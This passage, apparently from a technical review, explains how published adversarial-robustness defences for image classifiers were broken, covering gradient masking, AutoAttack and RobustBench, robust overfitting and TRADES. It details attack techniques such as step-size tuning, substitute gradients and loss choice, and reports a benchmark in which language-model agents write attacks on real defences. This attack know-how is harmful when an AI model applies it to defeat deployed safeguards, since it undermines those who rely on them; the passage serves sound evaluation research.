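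| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference kept 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network it was applied to scored 42.5% on its own, so nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training. The defences in the last two rows were partly robust. ME-Net deletes random pixels from images, fills them in again and trains on the results, which seemed to make the classifier slightly robust. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one adversarially trained detector per class, but it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

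Poorly tuned attacks, as well as masked gradients, made defences look robust. The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, which should not mask gradients. Its designers tested it with 10 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the permitted radius, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the permitted range only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

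Small faults in code also made defences look much more robust than they were. The error-correcting defence combined many networks through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that cancel mathematically but lose precision when computed. Removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss reduced accuracy under attack from 57% to below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong labels reduced it to below 5%. Another paper used a version of PGD that left out the sign function. A confident network can have a gradient of 10⁻⁵ or less, so without the sign function the attack took tiny steps. At one setting it succeeded 8.5% of the time, while the same code with a different loss succeeded more than 32%.

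Some defences appeared robust because their designers tested them with attacks that maximised the wrong quantity. For asymmetrical adversarial training, the designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. It could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, so even a perfect search for the maximum could fail to fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

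The k-winners-take-all defence masked gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image switches different units on and the loss jumps. Its designers tested it partly with transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a separately trained network and try them on the defended one. These attacks are often weak, because two networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy almost to zero.

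### Logit pairing on ImageNet

There were fewer ImageNet results to compare with, because adversarial training at that scale took so much computation. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network with PGD for about six days on 53 machines, each with a graphics processor. They also penalized differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. Adversarial training alone only teaches the network to give both images the same label, while the penalty also pushes it to represent them similarly.

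Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy at a radius of up to 16/255, four times the radius that later became standard. Their adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. These figures are all for targeted attacks, where the attacker must make the network output one particular wrong label out of a thousand. Kannan and colleagues argued that a successful untargeted attack means little, because it could just make the network confuse two similar breeds of dog.

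Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model that Kannan's group had released:

| Attack at 16/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Targeted, original paper | 27.9% |
| Targeted, Engstrom and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Untargeted, Engstrom and colleagues | 0.1% |

The targeted attack run by Engstrom and colleagues produced the chosen label on 98.6% of images. The main change was that they ran the attack for more steps. The original paper used at most 10 steps and the released code 20 by default. Accuracy dropped considerably at 100 steps, and Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000. Plots of the loss around test images suggested that the extra steps mattered because logit pairing had sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, with lower loss close to the original image. They also objected to the use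 of targeted attacks in the original test. Producing a particular label is harder for an attacker than producing any wrong label, so resistance to targeted attacks is a weaker claim for a defence.

Kannan's group accepted the result for the released model but replied that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the public model was not robust, but outsiders could not test the models behind the 27.9%.

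### Near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Ready-made attacks were enough to expose some defences. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of such attacks. Two papers from major conferences rank just above an ordinary undefended network in that table, which scores 0%. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), published at the computer-vision conference ICCV, has a clean accuracy of 89.16% and a robust accuracy of 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), from ICLR 2020, has a clean accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%, or 26 images.

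The ICCV method trains a network to keep the classes far apart in its hidden layers. Its designers reported that, under white-box attacks, it outperformed all the defences they compared it with, including Mądry's adversarial training, by a large margin. On RobustBench, which gives both methods a common test, Mądry's method scores 44.04%, higher than the ICCV method.

The ICLR method uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each pixel on each output. Adversarially trained networks tend to have derivatives in which a person can make out the object. The method trains a network to produce such image-like derivatives directly, and its designers concluded that this can improve robustness. But the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.26%, so it evidently learned to produce these derivatives without becoming robust.

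### Warning signs

Many of these failures were visible in the original papers. Carlini and colleagues listed the signs in their 2019 guidelines, and several follow from the fact that an attacker with more freedom can always copy an attacker with less. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and run a black-box attack, so black-box attacks should never do better. If they do, the white-box attack is relying on gradients that point in unhelpful directions. For example, adversarial examples made on another network cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. An iterative attack should likewise beat a one-step attack, and accuracy should never rise when ε grows, since the larger ball contains the smaller one.

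A working attack must also reduce accuracy to known levels when ε is large. With unlimited ε, the attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, accuracy must fall to the level of random guessing, as on MNIST. The paper proposing the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% at that radius. It cited the decline in accuracy as ε grew as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy that high at a radius of 0.5 suggests the gradients were masked.

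Other signs concern the attack's search for adversarial examples. If random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is not working properly. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further, the attack had not finished. If an adaptive attack does no better than one designed without knowledge of the defence, it is probably not adapted to the defence. This happened with mixup inference, which blends the input with other images before classifying it. The adaptive attack in its original evaluation averaged the results of several failed attacks. Averaging the gradients at each step would have given each attack a better direction.

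A defence can pass these checks and still be weak. Randomness also disrupts many black-box attacks, so their failure is weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust. ME-Net's designers had reported good results against two such attacks. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. Carlini and colleagues warned that useless defences could satisfy their whole checklist and that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's, did not satisfy all of it.

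### The designers' side

The early designers had few good attacks. The attack that Papernot and colleagues used fooled undefended MNIST networks more than 95% of the time, and in 2015 it was reasonable to report that distillation cut its success rate to 0.45%. But an attack that works well on ordinary networks can fail on a new design for superficial reasons. Later designers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what attack their own defence required. Few designers seem to have hidden anything. The designers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study had published their code or supplied it on request, and those of twelve confirmed that the study's results were accurate.

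The computation required also made some defences hard to test. Mixup inference runs the network on 15 blended images to classify one, and an attack repeats that work at every step. One version of ME-Net needed about a second to reconstruct each image, and adversarial training with it would have taken roughly ten years of processor time. Even Tramèr and colleagues left out some experiments for this reason, so a few of their robustness figures may still be too high.

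But limited compute is a better excuse for weak attacks in training than in testing. Running 250 PGD steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 2.5 million gradient computations, about as many as 50 ordinary passes through the training set. Most groups that can train a defence have enough compute to do that once. Athalye and colleagues also rejected the idea that a defence protects a network by making attacks slower. A network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

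Re-evaluating other people's defences was slow, and few researchers did it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them, since fewer than half came with complete code. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. Carlini's co-authors included Papernot, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had worked on two earlier defences, defensive distillation and logit pairing.

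## What does a standard attack with a public leaderboard fix, and what can still slip past it?

Until 2020, the designers of a defence usually chose the attack that tested it, including its step size, number of steps and loss function, and many chose badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed running the same four attacks on every defence with all settings fixed in advance. They called the set AutoAttack and offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard, launched the same year, reports every defence's accuracy under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

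### Four attacks with nothing to tune

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. In ordinary PGD someone has to choose the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong, as happened with the ensemble-diversity defence. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. With the standard budget of 100 steps, it runs a check after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found. Early steps explore the whole ball, and later ones refine the most promising perturbation.

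The two versions of APGD differ in the loss they maximise. The first uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice in training:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here z_j is the logit of class j and y is the correct class. Its gradient vanishes when the correct logit is far above the others, which is how defensive distillation had blocked attacks. For the second version Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

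$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The denominator is the largest logit minus the third-largest. The loss is positive only if the network misclassifies the image.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the next two largest logits are 8 and 5, and the rest are far lower. The DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. If a designer multiplies all logits by 100, the predictions stay the same and the loss is still −200/500 = −0.4. The gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't change either. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks with the total probability of the wrong classes, which falls from about 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, a number that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

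AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss to raise one particular wrong class above the correct one. The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. The targeted loss replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without this change, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target was the third-ranked class, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did.

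Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 models. But the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. The models' average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

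The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than the highest loss within a fixed radius. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards that boundary. Like targeted APGD, it tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, uses the network's output scores to decide which to keep, and stops after 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them.

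AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack succeeds, since an image counts as robust only if all four fail. An image that withstands all four has been through 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries, compared with 20 steps in Mądry's original CIFAR-10 test. More robust networks therefore take more computation to test.

### What the common test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, mostly from papers at recent leading conferences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a figure that the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components, averaging the gradient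 over 20 runs at each step. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Individual attack results show why the set needs more than one attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius for five of the models. The level-set defence adjusts where a network's decision boundary lies during training, and bilateral training perturbs the labels as well as the images.

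| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Bilateral training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
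| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

APGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the level-set defence's accuracy from its 81.30% on clean images, because the network's logits were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective again. FAB failed completely on k-winners-take-all but was the best single attack on bilateral training. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any of the 49 models, while cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points behind.

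On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 88.50% without tuning, only half a point above the best result from years of the public challenge. Square Attack alone reduced it to 88.56%, probably because the network's learned thresholds hide gradients from the other three.

The common test also changed the ranking of the defences. Among those tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best result reported in the original papers was 68.7%, from adversarial interpolation training. Under AutoAttack that model scored 36.45%, below Mądry's 44.04%. The new leader was a network trained with extra unlabelled images, whose score fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%. A researcher relying on the published figures in 2019 could easily have chosen the wrong idea to build on.

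### What RobustBench admits and records

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench around models that AutoAttack can test well. They set three entry conditions, which they said they would relax if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

An entry must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. A network that rounds its input, for instance, has zero gradients, so gradient attacks have no direction to follow. An evaluator can often get around this with BPDA, the substitute-gradient method that broke thermometer encoding, but has to choose a suitable substitute for each defence. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness from zero gradients alone.

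The network must be deterministic. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs often, but not always, restores the attack. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because the same image may get a different label on the next run. Croce and colleagues accepted that this condition excludes some useful methods, since randomisation can improve robustness and help produce certificates.

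The third condition excludes networks that solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image, as PixelDefend did. Computing gradients through that optimisation is difficult or takes a lot of computation, and evaluators usually have to write a loss by hand for each defence. Later evidence suggests that this condition has excluded little of value. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that optimise at test time. None was significantly better than an ordinary static defence, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect.

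Entrants must also publish a paper and give the maintainers the network's weights, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. RobustBench accepts results without weights only temporarily and marks them as unverified.

Croce and colleagues expected AutoAttack to overestimate the robustness of some models that met the conditions, so they added two safeguards. The first is a flag that marks a result as unreliable when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. As with thermometer encoding, such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. The second is a column for the best-known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other attack run on the model. The leaderboard ranks models by this column.

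### What slipped past

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard as of 2 April 2026, 16 of the 98 defended models had a best-known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. For 11 of the 16, the difference was at most 0.13 points. One of the other five, an ensemble called MixedNUTS, lost 0.37 points under its designers' own adaptive version of AutoAttack. The remaining four lost more, as RobustBench records:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Network it builds on | Flagged |
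|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | No |
| MeanSparse on a modified WRN-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | No |
| Neural ODE on WRN-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | Yes |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | n/a | Yes |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operator next to its activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. The operator compares each internal value, or feature, with the average for its channel, μ. If the feature a lies within a threshold T of that average, the operator replaces it with the average. Otherwise it leaves the feature alone:

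$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. For example, if μ = 2.0 and T = 0.5, the operator changes a feature of 2.1 to 2.0. An attack that raises the feature to 2.4 has no effect, because the operator still outputs 2.0. But if the attack raises it to 2.6, the operator leaves it unchanged, so the output jumps from 2.0 to 2.6.

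The operator therefore removes some small perturbations. It also makes the derivative zero inside the band, because its output there is constant. An attack at 2.1 gets no signal that raising this feature would eventually help, so it concentrates on features outside their bands. BPDA gives the operator a substitute derivative, normally 1. The attack can then keep pushing the feature from 2.1 through 2.4, although the output has not yet changed, until it leaves the band at 2.5.

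With this substitute gradient, the two versions of APGD reduced the larger MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. It lost first place to the network it was built on, which had 73.71%. The smaller one fell to 68.94%, about two points below its own base network. Under AutoAttack, the operator had appeared to add 1.6 and 1.0 points of robustness, but under the stronger attack both networks were slightly less robust with it than without it.

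MeanSparse met the non-zero gradient condition because many features lie outside their bands, so the network as a whole still has a usable gradient. This partial masking also explains why its robustness was overestimated by two or three points, while thermometer encoding's accuracy had fallen from 50% to zero. The flag was not triggered because Square Attack is weak against adversarially trained networks. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy at 53.10%, nine points higher than the full set of attacks did. Gradient masking has to weaken the white-box attacks considerably before Square Attack finds many images that they missed.

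Researchers still rely on Square Attack for more assurance than it can give. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reasons that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack scores, since Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs no gradients. That is a good argument that severe masking is absent, but MeanSparse is a counterexample for milder masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) reports an extra test on a defence similar to MeanSparse, a network with a soft threshold that sets small features to zero and shrinks the others. An attack that treated the threshold's derivative as 1 did about as well as the standard attack, so the reported robustness did not depend on the zero gradients.

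The neural-ODE defence, from 2021, adds a block that treats the network's features as the starting point of a path described by a differential equation and outputs the point where the path ends. The equation is meant to make paths that start close together settle at the same point, which should cancel small changes to the image. Under AutoAttack, the defended network's accuracy was nearly five points higher than the original network's. But an attacker can ignore the block, run APGD on the original network and try the resulting images on the defended one. Adding those images to the AutoAttack results reduced the defended network's accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the original network's.

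Other tests of the same defence on a smaller network support this conclusion. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that a longer version of AutoAttack, with twice as many APGD steps and more restarts, reduced the neural-ODE defence's robust accuracy by about nine points and that of the other defences only marginally. The black-box attack RayS also did better than AutoAttack against the neural-ODE defence, which is a further sign of gradient masking.

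The k-winners-take-all network prompted the flag. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks finished, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack's first estimate was therefore too high, but it had already shown that the 52.4% reported by the network's designers was much further off.

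These errors are rare, but they are concentrated at the top of the ranking. Replacing every AutoAttack score with the best-known figure lowers the average for the 98 models by only about a quarter of a point. But three of the five models with the highest AutoAttack scores, the two MeanSparse networks and the neural-ODE defence, later lost between 2.2 and 7.1 points. This may be partly because evaluators give record-holders more attention. Selection probably contributes too, because a model whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates is more likely to set a record.

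Some users of the leaderboard still miss the correction. In July 2026, Bunzel still called MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, using robust accuracy from the AutoAttack column. Using that column makes little difference to an average over many models, but it leads to the wrong choice of best model.

### A fixed test or a tailored one

The main advantage of a fixed test is that it makes results comparable. When each defence faces a different attack, a higher score may just mean that the attacker tried less hard. A fixed test is also more likely to be run, because researchers can use AutoAttack with a few lines of code and no expert help. RobustML, an earlier website that collected defences, relied on volunteers to test them, and Croce and colleagues found that evaluations arrived too rarely to give an overview of the field.

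A shared test can also keep new attacks from becoming too specialised. Researchers had long tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained networks, one of them Mądry's. On his CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks eventually differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to these two networks. They published the weights of more than 80 models so that researchers could test attacks on a wider range.

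AutoAttack still takes enough compute that some researchers shorten it, which makes their results less comparable with the leaderboard's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because every model gets the same test, but the difference is almost as large as the 0.61-point gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. Attacks that need less compute may make such shortcuts unnecessary. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes a version of APGD that is almost as effective as the targeted one but doesn't need to attack each wrong class separately.

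The case for adaptive tests is that designers can overfit a defence to a fixed, public attack. A designer who tries twenty variants of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score will tend to pick one whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates, even without intending to cheat. Even a plausible score can be too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence that had scored well, but not implausibly well, under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise as meaningful, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. The defence nevertheless relied on gradient masking, and better attacks showed that it was much less robust than claimed.

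Another criticism is that the fixed test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at a radius of 8/255 are so large that simple detectors recognise almost all of them, and that such attacks would therefore rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair point about attackers who don't know about the detector, but AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and Carlini and Wagner had shown that attackers who know about a detector can usually evade it.

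The two kinds of test work best together, because the lowest accuracy under any attack is the closest estimate of true robustness. RobustBench's "best-known" column reports that lowest figure, but not all models have been attacked with equal effort. For 82 of the 98 models, the figure is the AutoAttack score, which could mean that adaptive attacks failed to lower it or that nobody tried any. The flag is of limited help here, since its status is unknown for 31 models, most of them older entries.

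Adaptive tests are scarce because they take skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they examined. Language models can now do some of this work by writing a new attack for each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the description and code of a defence and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real research defences and 87% of a simplified set written for teaching.

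In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) described building the benchmark by narrowing more than 600,000 papers down to 211 with distinct defences and public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these, which yielded 51 implementations. The 24 simplified defences came from a course on evaluating robustness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the simplified defences, 75% and 79%, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones and Sonnet 13%. The gap between the two sets suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working with messy research code.

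The best result on real defences was 21% in the March 2025 version, a few months before the 37% result. Newer models have since overtaken the ones behind all these figures, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. They also don't show how many methods have been proved useless, because some of the implementations were simplified or may have had poor settings.

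## What is robust overfitting, and how did it distort comparisons between defences?

Most defences that withstood strong attacks used adversarial training, and dozens of papers proposed improvements to it. The gains they reported depended heavily on when each group stopped training, which was easy to overlook.

In ordinary training, the stopping point hardly matters. A large network can classify every training image correctly and still do well on new ones, so researchers usually train for as long as they can. Many save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each epoch, or pass through the training set, and keep the best one, which is usually one of the last because test performance tends to improve gradually until the end.

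Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training behaves differently from standard training. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment with a WRN-28-10 network, training it for 200 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They measured robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so lower is better.

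Robust error on the test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, equivalent to 820 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Robust error on the training images kept falling, so the second half of training made the network better at resisting attacks on images it had already seen but worse on new ones. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting.

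Clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so a researcher who tracked only clean accuracy would have kept the final, less robust network.

### How widespread it is

The same thing happened on three other datasets and under both distance measures. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. "Best" is the lowest robust test error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

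| Dataset | Attack limit | Best | Final | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
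| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The two ImageNet results are the most dramatic but the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues took two networks that another group had released and continued training them at a low learning rate. The ℓ∞ network's robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, and both errors fluctuated widely between epochs. Some of the rise in robust error was therefore due to a general loss of accuracy, which did not happen on CIFAR-10.

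The ℓ2 radius for ImageNet is uncertain because the paper gives it as 76/255 in one place, 128/255 in another and 3 in an appendix. The most plausible value is 3, since the attack took seven steps of length 0.5, and a single step is already longer than 76/255.

Robust overfitting also occurred when models were trained with FGSM instead of PGD. In a CIFAR-10 run set up to avoid catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur in single-step training, robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which shows up only on new images.

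Rice and colleagues tried four smoother learning-rate schedules, and each still led to robust overfitting. The best checkpoint from each was also worse than the best one from the schedule with sudden drops. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust error began to rise before any drop, so robust overfitting does not require one. A short schedule can, however, end before robust overfitting begins. A 50-epoch FGSM run, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, finished with a robust error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run.

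### Wider networks and regularisation

In classical statistics, a model with too many adjustable parameters overfits. In deep networks, however, test error often falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent. Training for longer also lets a network fit its data more closely, so one might expect continued training to bring the error down again.

Rice and colleagues tested the effect of size by training 28-layer wide residual networks of different widths. The final robust error did show double descent, with the second fall starting at a width factor of about 5. At every width, though, the final network was clearly worse than its best checkpoint:

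| Width factor | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width improved both figures but left a seven-point gap between them. Making a network larger and training it for longer therefore have opposite effects on robustness, even though both allow a closer fit to the training data.

Rice and colleagues found that the usual remedies for overfitting were no better than early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out data. On an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), early stopping gave a robust error of 46.9%. Two of the other remedies add a penalty to the loss, based on the weights' absolute values (ℓ1) or squares (ℓ2). Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 extra photographs labelled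 by an ordinary classifier.

| Method, at its best setting | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The paper's appendix lists the final figure for the ℓ2 penalty as 51.4%, but the 8.8-point rise listed beside it fits only 55.2%. Either figure is worse than the result with early stopping. Stronger penalties removed the gap between training and test error, but only by raising both.

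Adding the penalties, cutout or mixup to early stopping lowered robust test error by at most 0.4 points, less than the sampling error of about 0.5 points on 10,000 test images. Only the extra photographs made a clear difference, reducing the best error to 40.2%. With them, robust test error no longer rose steadily, but it varied by almost ten points between epochs, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

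### How TRADES came to look so much better

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES, the best-known rival to plain PGD training, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Plain PGD training minimises the loss on attacked images. TRADES minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for predictions that an attacker can change:

$$L\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(x),p(x+\delta)\big)$$

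Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, L is the cross-entropy loss, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the probabilities most, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at δ = 0 both the difference and its gradient are zero.

In TRADES, β sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust error fell from 55.3% to 49.4%, while clean error rose from 13.0% to 18.3%. Logit pairing used a similar penalty, but its attack was designed to raise the ordinary classification loss, while the TRADES attack maximises the penalty itself.

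On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached a robust error of 43.4% under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.0% for Mądry's network. The two networks came from different stages of training, so the apparent 9.6-point gain could not be credited to a better loss function alone. The released TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, almost exactly when robust error is lowest. Mądry's group trained for 200 epochs without early stopping.

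Rice and colleagues removed this difference in two ways. They first stopped plain PGD training early and measured an error of 42.3% under the attack that Zhang's group had used, slightly lower than the published TRADES error. Their network was also slightly smaller, with 28 layers compared with 34. They then ran the TRADES code on Mądry's 200-epoch schedule, and its robust error rose to 50.6% by the end, close to the 51.4% of plain PGD training.

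Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that, besides stopping early, Rice's group had used a higher weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update and has the same effect as an ℓ2 penalty. Rice's group used 0.0005, while Mądry's group and the TRADES code used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks with both values and kept the best checkpoint of each. Under ten-step PGD, plain PGD training had a robust error of 47.9% with the lower value and 43.4% with the higher one. Early stopping alone would therefore probably have closed only part of the gap to TRADES, and the higher weight decay closed the rest.

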